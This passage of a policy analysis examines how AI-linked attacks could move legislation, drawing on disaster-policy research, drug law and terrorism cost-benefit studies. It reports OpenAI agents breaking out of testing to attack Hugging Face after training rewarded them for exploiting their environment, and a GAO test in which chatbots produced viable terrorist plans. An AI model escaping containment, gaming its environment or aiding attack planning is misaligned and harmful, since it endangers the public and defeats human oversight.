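On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

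An outside audit addresses the July failure better than a kill switch, because an auditor could check whether a company's test environments contain its agents and whether anyone would notice if they didn't. But each company will hire its own auditor a month before its standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the company against. The published commitments include no penalty for missing a deadline.

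According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the federal centre for AI safety, which tests AI for the government and is part of the Commerce Department, were recently told to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about their independence. Trahan had argued in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open where the public can see it".

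### The states and the courts

State officials could investigate OpenAI without waiting for Congress. In late August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company over the incident, and other state attorneys general also made requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's August report may help the state prove this. In it, the company said that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI can answer that the pattern may have become obvious only after an investigation. The court will probably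 need to know who had seen the warning signs by early July and what they did about them.

The lawsuit reached court about four months after the attack, while every federal bill was still pending. Unlike a voluntary accord, it can also force OpenAI to produce documents. But it concerns one company's conduct, and any resulting rule may take years.

### Chatbots and attack planning

On 18 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a report on a different danger, the use of chatbots to plan terrorist attacks. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks in the United States. All four produced plans the GAO considered viable, each in less than 12 hours. According to Associated Press' *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), the companies largely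 replied that they were still improving their safeguards.

This work was not a response to the Hugging Face attack either. The GAO began it in December 2025 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and ran the tests in spring 2026. The models have changed since then, so the same products may respond differently now. A viable plan from a chatbot also does not show how much more a person could do with the chatbot than without it.

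Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and has promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. A Democratic chair can give a bill a hearing it might not have had in 2026, but the bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a veto override.

The hearings will also have to distinguish between two problems. The GAO tested whether chatbots help people who ask for something terrible, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Stricter refusals might reduce the first risk and do nothing about the second. They could even make an attack harder to contain, since refusals by commercial models led Hugging Face's staff to look for a Chinese one.

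## Estimating how far an attack would move policy

Birkland estimates that it takes about two years to see how much an event mattered. But staff in a legislature or an AI company have to decide in the first week whether to expect a new law, because finding a sponsor or preparing a witness takes time. They can make a usable estimate by looking up how often comparable attacks have led to laws, then adjusting for what they can already see. This estimate doesn't cover whether a law passed quickly would be a good one.

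### What makes a disaster count

Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, models why some disasters get more attention than others. The model includes deaths and damage, the amount of media coverage, scope (how many people the event could reasonably affect), the mobilisation of groups that want to discuss the event, and the tone of those groups' attitudes towards existing policy.

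The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and more laws followed earthquakes. Birkland traces at least four California laws to the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, including rules on hospitals and on building near faults. Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but did not create one for wind until 2004. Hurricane Andrew, which exposed shoddy construction in Florida in 1992, was the only hurricane he found with a comparable influence on state policy.

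He gives several reasons. Earthquakes had a large community of professionals who pressed for a national programme. Nobody can forecast earthquakes, so people dread them more and are more willing to build against them. Several big ones also struck the same state, which had the engineers to apply the lessons. Protecting against earthquakes mostly takes engineering, whereas protecting against hurricanes relies on restricting land use, which is generally unpopular.

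Pictures and pressure groups mattered a lot after oil spills. Television showed oiled animals in what viewers thought of as untouched wilderness. After the Exxon Valdez spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less, and when they did, they talked about spills in general. But after Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry testified willingly because it could argue that its safety systems had worked. Who volunteers for the first hearings is therefore a useful early sign of how far an attack may move policy.

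These findings are about attention. Birkland later pointed out that he had measured how much the agenda grew after an event, without studying what people said about it.

An AI-linked attack would share some of the earthquake's advantages in moving policy. It would come without a forecast, and AI safety researchers already have proposals. Requiring developers to test their systems and keep records would resemble a building code, while checking the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot would be closer to a ban on building near the beach.

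### From attention to law

The cases in Japan, the United States and Canada suggest three more things to check.

How far an attack moves policy depends partly on whether legislative text is ready. Brookings describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. A bill with sponsors from both parties that a committee has already amended meets that standard, but a speech or a list of principles doesn't.

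Another factor is whether the executive wants the law. A US president who opposes a bill can veto it, and the bill then fails unless two-thirds of each house votes to override. In Canada the cabinet largely controls what Parliament debates, so government support matters even more.

The last factor is whether there is a clear culprit, especially one that a new law can reach. Exxon and Aum Shinrikyo still existed after the event, so legislators could regulate them. A lone attacker who dies in the attack leaves legislators with nobody to punish, and existing law usually covers what he did. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced their bills only once OpenAI said the agents were its own.

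The table counts the days from each event to the day the measure became law. For the AI Kill Switch Act, the count starts with OpenAI's statement on 21 July 2026.

| Measure | Event | Days to law | What helped or held it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 9/11 | 7 | Very short, and almost unopposed |
| Chemical Weapons Prohibition Law | Tokyo sarin attack | 16 | Japan had already signed the treaty behind it |
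| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act | Uvalde school shooting, 2022 | 32 | Senators from both parties agreed on modest steps |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 9/11 | 45 | Officials had asked for many of the powers before |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 9/11 | 69 | The two houses disagreed about who should employ airport screeners |
| Religious Corporations Law revision | Tokyo sarin attack | 263 | The governing party pushed harder after a bad election |
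| Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act | Oklahoma City bombing | 371 | Bills existed, but members of both parties distrusted new police powers |
| Homeland Security Act | 9/11 | 440 | The president resisted until mid-2002 |
| Bill C-34 | Tumbler Ridge shooting | Not law on day 298 | Tabled on day 120 and still in committee, tied to a social media age limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face break-in | Not law on day 137 | Introduced on day 2, but the president opposed new restrictions |

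In all five cases that took less than ten weeks, the president or cabinet wanted a law from the start. Having a text ready was not enough to pass a law quickly, as the 1996 act shows. Other bills took longer to pass, so it is too early to write off Bill C-34 or the Kill Switch Act, neither of which has yet taken as long as the 1996 act did.

A treaty depends on more conditions than a national law does. The Option Space, a newsletter that examined several past disasters, found that disasters were more likely to produce international agreements when the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests were aligned, and both a solution and a trusted institution already existed. Chernobyl met these conditions and led to two binding conventions within five months. Three Mile Island led to none, and the 2011 Fukushima accident, which had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl,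 led only to a non-binding plan.

### Attacks that changed little

Every completed measure in the table is one that somebody succeeded in getting adopted, so anyone who relies on the table will overestimate how much law an attack will produce. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and injured more than a thousand. Congress added a few terrorism offences to a large crime act the next year, but President Clinton's counterterrorism bill did not advance until after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

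The December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, which killed twenty children and six staff, is harder to explain. Coverage was enormous, President Obama wanted a law, and senators had drafted a measure to extend background checks on gun buyers. In April 2013, 54 senators voted for it, six short of the 60 it needed. Almost every factor on the list favoured the measure except the strength of the opposition.

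To avoid choosing cases that suit an argument, it helps to set a rule first. Between 1993 and 2024, nine attacks on American soil killed at least twenty people. Within two years, Congress had passed a law prompted by five of them:

- the Oklahoma City bombing
- 9/11
- the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007
- the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017
- the Uvalde shooting

Congress passed no major gun control law in response to the mass shootings at Sandy Hook in 2012, Orlando in 2016, Las Vegas in 2017 or El Paso in 2019. After Las Vegas, the executive branch banned bump stocks, the devices the gunman had used to fire faster, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024.

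About half of the nine very deadly attacks led to some federal law. The laws after Virginia Tech and Sutherland Springs mainly improved the records used for background checks, which few people opposed. Only 9/11 quickly led to major new duties for whole industries. The sample is very small, and seven of the nine attacks were shootings. Gun laws are unusually hard to pass in the United States, so the count may understate the chances of a law on AI.

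Sometimes Congress also lacks the power to do what people demand. Birkland found that after the 1999 Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games and lax parenting, among other things. Congress could not easily regulate entertainment, it does not run schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun controls. Congress ended up with tougher penalties and money for school security.

State legislation needs a separate forecast. Researchers writing in The Conversation used more than 20,000 firearm bills to compare states where mass shootings had occurred with all the others. In the year after a mass shooting, a state's legislature considered 15 per cent more firearm bills, and deadlier shootings had larger effects. But some of the laws that states passed loosened gun restrictions, so we can't infer from a forecast of more laws whether they will tighten or loosen regulation.

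### The AI-linked attacks of 2025

Three AI-linked attacks received national attention in the United States in 2025, and none of them led to a federal law.

On 1 January Matthew Livelsberger, a serving Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries, according to The News International. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy fireworks, which the sheriff called a "game changer", according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI replied that the information was already public online, Carrier Management (2025) reported. If so, this was incidental use. A truck attack in New Orleans killed fourteen people the same day and drew much of the attention.

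On 17 May Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Four bystanders went to hospital, according to the Long Beach Post. Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research explosives, but prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying the chemicals. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reported that Park had shipped Bartkus 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate. In this case ammonium nitrate was the clearest target for a new law, because the federal rules on its sale that Congress ordered in 2007 were still unfinished.

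In November Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The AI did most of the work, so this was execution under human direction and technically the most important of the three. It was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because nobody was visibly hurt and Anthropic had known about the campaign for roughly two months before the public did.

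Six days after Anthropic's report, the House passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by voice vote. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for five years. The vote does not appear to have been a quick reaction, since the debate in the Congressional Record (2025) does not mention any of the three attacks. Speakers talked about propaganda by Islamic State and al-Qaeda, and the sponsor, August Pfluger, cited a hearing on that subject earlier in the year. LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee the next day.

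### Repeated attacks

Birkland suspects that events stop focusing attention once they become frequent. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* offers some evidence for this. The study used Google searches to track public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The study attributes the decline to information overload, misinformation and political polarisation. Eighteen storms is a small sample, though, since hurricanes vary widely in strength and in how many people live in their path. Searches also measure public interest rather than what legislators are working on.

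Other evidence suggests that an attack's effect on policy may depend on what other shocks happen around it. When Kingdon interviewed transportation experts in the late 1970s, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after two major crashes within about eight months. One crash might have seemed like a fluke. Birkland thinks the anthrax letters added to the effect of 9/11 in the same way. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Simon MacDougall, chief strategist for privacy and AI at the data company ZoomInfo, told a 2026 privacy and AI conference in Dublin that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He mentioned timing, public pressure, media reaction and how shocks combine.

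Repeated attacks probably build pressure to change policy while each one still surprises people, and weaken it once people know what to expect. A practical test is to compare the new attack's first week of news coverage with that of the last attack of similar size. If the new attack gets much less, forecasters should lower their estimate of how far policy will move.

### A worked estimate

Suppose that in March 2027 the emergency-call systems of three Ohio cities stop working for nine hours, and eleven people die before an ambulance reaches them. Four days later the FBI arrests two brothers. They had told an AI agent made by an American company to get into the systems and shut them down, and it did. A congressional aide could work through the case like this.

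1. Write down the question. "Will this change policy?" is too vague to be wrong about. The aide makes three forecasts: any federal law prompted by the attack within two years, a federal law putting binding duties on AI developers within two years, and such a law within ten weeks.

2. Start from past cases. Five of the nine deadliest attacks led to some federal law, and one led to major duties for whole industries. Eleven deaths is below the threshold for that list, so the starting points should be a little lower, perhaps 45 per cent and 10 per cent.

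3. Check harm, coverage, scope and mobilisation. The harm is serious but open to dispute, since some of the eleven might have died anyway. Recordings of unanswered calls would keep the story on television. Almost anyone might need an ambulance, so the scope is wide. Firefighters' unions and county officials would demand money for better systems, and AI safety groups would demand rules for developers.

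4. Check the text, the executive and the culprit. The AI bills of 2026 will have expired with the old Congress in January, but sponsors can reintroduce them in a day. President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. The brothers have committed crimes under existing law, but the company is a culprit that a new law could reach.

5. Count the opponents. Several AI company leaders have called for the industry to slow down, which weakens the usual resistance. A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the parties disagree about overriding state laws.

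6. Give ranges. The aide might put the chance of any federal law at 35 to 60 per cent, most likely money for emergency-call systems. The chance of binding duties on developers within two years might be 10 to 25 per cent, because the drafted bills and the industry's position slightly outweigh the president's opposition. Within ten weeks it would be 3 per cent at most.

7. Revise on day 14 and day 70, and keep the old figures. By day 14 the president will probably have taken a position and the FBI may know more about what the agent did. By day 70 the fast route will have closed.

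These ranges are judgements, and another careful person could differ by ten points. It is more useful to agree beforehand on what would change them. The table gives rough new ranges for binding duties on AI developers within two years if only one factor changed.

| New evidence | Revised chance |
|---|---|
| The president says he will sign a particular bill | 40–60% |
| A second AI-linked attack within a month hits a different kind of target | 20–40% |
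| No committee has scheduled a vote on an AI bill by day 70 | 5–15% |
| The FBI finds that the brothers broke in with ordinary tools and used the agent only to look up addresses | Under 5% |

The FBI finding would hardly change the chance of money for emergency-call systems, since the systems would have failed either way.

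## Judging whether laws passed after a shock make people safer

An aide who expects an attack to produce a law still has to decide whether to support that law. Many scholars think protective laws usually originate in disasters, a view that *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls a commonplace in the study of regulation. Critics reply that frightened people demand protection against the wrong things, and that politicians supply it without considering the cost. The history of American drug law gives some support to each side.

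### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

In the 1930s an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted Congress to replace the 1906 law that allowed this. To make its case, the agency exhibited products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors", but the replacement bill still stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, an FDA history.

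In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains that the FDA could seize the medicine only because its label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

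President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after doctors reported the first deaths. Those deaths had led Congress to add a section requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This requirement closely matched the cause of the deaths, since a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was poisonous. The rest of the act dealt with older complaints, such as dangerous cosmetics and the FDA's unclear right to inspect factories. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes how the act turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that evaluated new ones.

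The 1938 law later helped prevent a much larger disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad prescribed for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it for the American market because the company's safety data were inadequate. But the manufacturer had already given the drug to about 1,200 American doctors. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, some 20,000 patients took it in an unregulated trial. The FDA linked birth defects in 17 American children to the drug.

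Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on high drug prices and misleading drug advertising since 1959. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he reintroduced his bill with provisions that the agency had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Both houses passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. Some of its provisions fit the disaster much better than others.

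| What the 1962 law did | Connection to thalidomide |
|---|---|
| Required the FDA to approve a drug before anyone sold it, where previously a company could start selling after 60 days if the agency did not object | Close. Kelsey had to keep raising objections to stop the clock. |
| Required patients in drug trials to give informed consent | Close. Many American patients did not know that the drug was experimental. |
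| Made companies report serious side effects | Fairly close. Earlier reports could have shortened the disaster abroad. |
| Made companies prove in controlled studies that a drug worked | None. Thalidomide did work as a sedative. |
| Put the FDA in charge of prescription drug advertising | Little. This came from Kefauver's original concerns. |

Critics of the 1962 law mainly object to its requirement that companies prove a drug works. Hooper and Henderson (2024) point out in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 rules already covered. They argue that the requirement led to deaths because companies developed fewer useful drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of about 42 chemically new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

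The law probably explains part of that fall. Britain had no comparable rule, and its drug research also became less productive during the 1960s, though the decline was smaller. A count of new drugs also doesn't show how many lives the missing ones would have saved, because some of them would not have worked. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, and reviewers eventually judged about three in ten of them ineffective. The requirement to prove that drugs work may well have been worth having, but thalidomide was a poor argument for it. Anyone judging a law passed after a shock should therefore assess each provision separately.

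### The same accident, different laws

*Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, looks for patterns in ten case studies of how rich democracies responded to offshore oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to tighter standards, new disclosure rules and reorganised agencies. The editors favour standing expert bodies that can investigate a crisis before legislators decide what caused it.

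Countries can respond very differently to the same shock. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided within months to close all its nuclear reactors, while France kept its own and added emergency equipment. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha later estimated that Germany's closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced the reactors. That estimate relies on a model of what would have happened without the closures, and it leaves out any accident they prevented. Still, a law can remove a widely feared danger while increasing one that few people notice.

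### How a fear can outrun the evidence

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a society can come to fear something far more than the evidence justifies. An availability cascade is a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so that they repeat it more. It works like this:

1. An event gives people a vivid example of a danger. Most of them know little else about it, so they judge how likely it is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic.
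2. Campaigners, officials or journalists repeat the example and compare it with earlier disasters. Kuran and Sunstein call people who do this to advance a cause "availability entrepreneurs", though many of them sincerely believe in the danger.
3. Some listeners accept the claim because others seem to. If three neighbours think the ground is poisoned, a fourth may reasonably assume that they can't all be wrong.
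4. Other listeners have doubts but keep quiet, or pretend to agree, so that nobody calls them stupid or callous.
5. Newcomers mistake the silence for agreement. As sceptics drop out, the next newcomer hears even fewer doubts, until politicians face what looks like a consensus.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health, and Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised them. Official tests found low levels of carcinogens that the federal Environmental Protection Agency did not consider threatening. But the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 a flawed study of chromosome damage reached the press before other scientists had reviewed it, and President Carter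 soon ordered the relocation of 700 more families.

Congress passed the Superfund law that year to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody had proved that the waste at Love Canal posed a significant risk. State health researchers later found more premature births than expected among former residents, and more birth defects in boys, which weakens this example more than it weakens their theory.

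An AI-linked attack could easily set off a cascade, because few people can check for themselves what a model contributed, and a politician who questions its role may sound indifferent to the victims. But a cascade can form around a real danger. The outcry over the elixir in 1937 probably spread in much the same way, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often force governments to deal with neglected problems. We therefore can't learn much about whether a fear is justified from how it spread.

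Kuran and Sunstein want institutions that can restrain public fear while it is still growing. Their proposed "circuit breakers" include peer review of the science, a cost-benefit test, and a legal presumption that a rule should do more good than harm. One of their examples is TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. Many people suspected a bomb, and officials proposed expensive security measures before investigators concluded that the explosion was an accident. Kuran and Sunstein expected that a cost-benefit test would have stopped most of those proposals, because higher fares would lead some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. The study of baggage screening after 9/11 later found signs of this shift to driving.

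In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object to Sunstein's faith in experts. They argue that disputes about risk are partly disputes about what kind of society people want, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. A parent who objects to a chatbot discussing suicide with a teenager may be acting on values, not a mistaken estimate of deaths. Kahan and colleagues do not defend panic, though, and they admit that it is hard to design procedures that are both rational and respectful of people's values. A cost-benefit test can show legislators what a law would give up for each death it prevents, but they would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

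### Counting the cost of homeland security

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied such a test to American spending after 9/11. They multiplied three numbers to get the yearly benefit:

- the chance of a successful attack without the new measures
- the loss that such an attack would cause
- the share of the risk that the new measures remove

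The new security measures are worth their cost only if the losses they prevent each year exceed what they cost that year. By 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than before the September 11 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the older measures, together with a more watchful public, had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 per cent. They then calculated how many attacks a year the country would have had to face without the new spending for that spending to be worthwhile. If each attack caused $100 million in losses, the answer is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667 a year.

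| Kind of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| The London transport bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | About one a year |
| A nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York | $5 trillion | One every 30 years |

Even if the spending had removed 90 per cent of the risk instead of 45, the country would still have needed more than 800 Times Square-type attacks a year to justify it. A later version of the calculation, in the Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States*, gave a lower but still high threshold of 15 attacks a year like London's, or one 9/11 about every three years.

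The method has weaknesses, however. Nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without the spending, and Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that relaxing security might increase the danger. Their estimate that airport delays cause 500 extra road deaths a year is about four times the study's rough estimate for a single quarter of 2002, so it assumes that travellers kept avoiding airports at the same rate. An average over all the spending also hides differences between measures. Stronger cockpit doors might pass the test even though the spending as a whole fails it, and Mueller and Stewart say some measures may be cost-effective.

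They also found that the Department of Homeland Security had often scored possible targets by adding points for likelihood, vulnerability and consequences. Likelihood counted for only 20 of the 100 points, so a target that nobody would ever attack could outrank one that terrorists were certain to hit. Legislators make a similar mistake when they describe the worst thing an AI system could do and leave out how likely it is.

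Most of the disagreement is about the last row of the table. Someone who thinks terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb in New York once every 20 years without the spending should conclude that the spending was worth it. Mueller and Stewart answer that this person should favor spending the money on preventing nuclear terrorism instead of on general protection.

The same problem is harder for AI. Suppose that a rule on testing AI models costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk from AI-linked attacks. It would break even if the country otherwise faced one $20 billion attack a year, or one $1 trillion attack every 50 years. Past attacks provide some evidence about how often $20 billion attacks happen and almost none about $1 trillion attacks. Mueller and Stewart ask anyone who expects a break with the historical record to explain why. For AI, the explanation would be that attackers'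 tools are improving quickly. Tests of what the models can do are better evidence of that improvement than old attack statistics.

Another objection to restraint is that it is too politically dangerous for any government. Mueller and Stewart think politicians overestimate this danger. In 1983 a suicide bomber killed 241 American service members in Lebanon. President Reagan made some speeches, withdrew the troops and won re-election the next year.

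### Should people who worry about AI count on a shock?

Some people who work on AI risk expect a warning shot to bring the laws they want, but others in the field have given several reasons to doubt this.

Before 9/11, the advocates of removing Saddam Hussein were one faction among several, and George W. Bush had campaigned against nation-building. The attacks seemed to confirm the advocates' general view that rogue states threatened the United States, although Iraq had no part in them. An AI-linked attack could likewise give control of policy to whichever faction's outlook it seems to confirm. That might be the people who fear that AI will escape human control, even if the attack was an ordinary crime committed with a chatbot. They might then choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly, and a visible failure could discredit them for years. In Iraq, the occupation authorities quickly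 dismissed most of the army, and the Iraq war later damaged many of the politicians who had voted for it.

The Iraq comparison rests on one case, which depended on a president whom the faction could persuade. After the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump continued to oppose new restrictions, and their supporters did not gain control of policy. The comparison is more useful for showing what could happen than for estimating how likely it is.

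Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people learn from an event only if they have been prepared to understand it. The event has to provide evidence they already knew would count, in a form they recognise at once, and suggest what to do next. One campaigner imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it decides they would be better off dead. The first hospital blames a power cut, the second blames a faulty software update, and one victim's relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators identify the AI system as the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

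The 1938 law partly supports this argument. The FDA had spent years showing people what they could legally buy, so when the elixir killed children, its commissioner could say at once what was wrong with the law. But Japan banned sarin within weeks without first educating the public about chemical weapons, because it had a treaty to work from and nobody doubted what had killed the passengers. Teaching the public matters most when the cause is hard to see, as it often will be with AI.

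Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, accepts that shocks can move policy but expects them to move it in unhelpful directions. France saw Germany's behaviour in the 1930s as a wake-up call and hurried to finish the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications. In 1940 the German army went around it. Leicht fears a similar mistake with AI, for three main reasons:

- Investigators may establish AI's part in a cyberattack or an epidemic only after the policy window has closed, so legislators will have fixed something else, such as firewalls.
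- The first shock may concern a lesser problem, such as a fake video that causes a market panic, and give influence to people with little interest in the larger dangers.
- Once legislators have taken positions on the first shock, later ones may not change their minds.

The Hugging Face break-in fits part of this account, since it did little visible damage and Leicht expects near-misses to have little political effect. His third reason is less convincing, because early laws shape later ones but seldom prevent them. Congress passed a drug law in 1938 and another in 1962 that repaired weaknesses in the first. It legislated on terrorism in 1996 and far more forcefully in 2001. Leicht recommends faster ways of identifying AI's role in harm, and alliances with groups such as trade unions that a different kind of shock might suddenly make important.

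A more optimistic view is that nobody needs to wait for a disaster to get strict limits on AI. Its supporters say that concern about AI has grown quickly without one, and that job losses or plain explanation could build enough support. They also reject the usual comparisons with past disasters, because most of those did not threaten the politicians who had failed to prevent them, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including politicians. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because governments took them seriously before anyone had exploded one.

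Governments took the idea of a nuclear bomb seriously before one existed, but they responded by building it. The main agreements limiting nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima, and after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two superpowers close to war. Recent AI law gives the optimists better support. California and New York both passed laws on the most capable models in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and without a disaster to prompt them. Those laws are much weaker than the limits many optimists want, so they do not show that explanation alone would be enough to bring about a pause.

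### Would a crackdown drive AI development into hiding?

Some people who take AI risk seriously also worry about a warning shot that succeeds in prompting a crackdown. They expect the crackdown to stop the most advanced projects in one country while others continue abroad or in secret, perhaps with less care. This would delay dangerous AI but make a safe outcome less likely. In their view, only an international ban at least as strict as the controls on nuclear weapons would help, not rules for a few technology companies.

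One reply is that a delay has value if researchers use it to make AI systems safer. Its value depends on how long it lasts and whether they can work during it. Another reply is that a secret project would be hard to hide, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that use a great deal of electricity. This second reply is fairly strong for now, but it weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing power, and it doesn't apply to a government that builds openly.

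The drug laws offer some evidence on whether companies move abroad to avoid regulation. After 1962, American companies introduced many new medicines in Britain and other countries before introducing them at home. But they still wanted to sell in the United States, so they had to satisfy the FDA. A rule on selling in a large market therefore has some influence on companies that work elsewhere, but much less on an AI laboratory that never intends to sell its most capable system.

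Secrecy is also a risk inside a single country. A law that applied only to released models would not cover prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, and would give companies a reason not to release their most capable systems. Legislators could reduce that incentive by applying the same duties to models that companies use internally.

### A checklist for a proposed law

In the invented Ohio attack, two brothers used an AI agent to shut down emergency-call systems. Suppose a senator responds with a bill requiring AI companies to check the identity of everyone who uses an agent. A legislative aide could work through five questions about the bill in an afternoon.

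1. **Does it address the cause?** Write the cause in one sentence before reading the bill, then mark each provision that touches it. In Ohio the agent obeyed an order to break in, and the call systems had no working backup. Anonymity was not the problem, since the FBI arrested the brothers four days later.

2. **Would it have prevented the attack?** Imagine the attack again with the law in force, and let the attackers adapt. The brothers could have shown their real papers, or run a freely downloadable model at home. The bill might have put off a more nervous pair.

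3. **Does it reach the larger risk?** Name that risk, since "AI" is too broad to test a provision against. If it is agents that do harm nobody asked for, checking users' identities does nothing, because no user wanted the harm. A provision can fail the second question and still deserve support here. A duty to contain agents during testing would not have stopped the brothers, but it could prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

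4. **What does it displace?** Count the money, the officials' time and the ways in which people will change their behaviour. The people who would run the identity scheme could be installing backup phone lines instead. Some honest users would move to models with fewer safeguards to avoid showing their papers. A break-even sum like Mueller and Stewart's, even with rough numbers, will show how many such attacks the bill's supporters must be expecting.

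5. **Can it be undone?** Ask what would remain the day after repeal. Companies would already hold identity records on millions of people, and thieves might have copied them. A merged department is also hard to separate, as FEMA's years inside Homeland Security show. An expiry date makes legislators look at a law again, but it cannot retrieve the data.

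## Establishing what part AI played

The first item on the aide's checklist was to write the cause of the attack in one sentence. After an AI-linked attack, that sentence has to include what the AI system did, and whoever writes the first version may have little more evidence than a seized phone with a chatbot on it. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an attack, and with what confidence. Investigators got it badly wrong in several of the cases in earlier sections, often because they relied on evidence that would have looked much the same if their suspect had been innocent.

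### Six steps

1. Fix what happened. Write a timeline of the physical events, from the first preparations to the last injury, without mentioning AI. Otherwise investigators tend to look for places where a chatbot could fit.

2. Identify the people and systems. List everyone who took part, the accounts they used, the exact model behind each account, and who was running it. A shared laptop can put one person's chats into another person's case.

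3. Assign a level of involvement, using the table below. Choose the lowest level that explains all the evidence, and write "undetermined" if the evidence for any level is missing.

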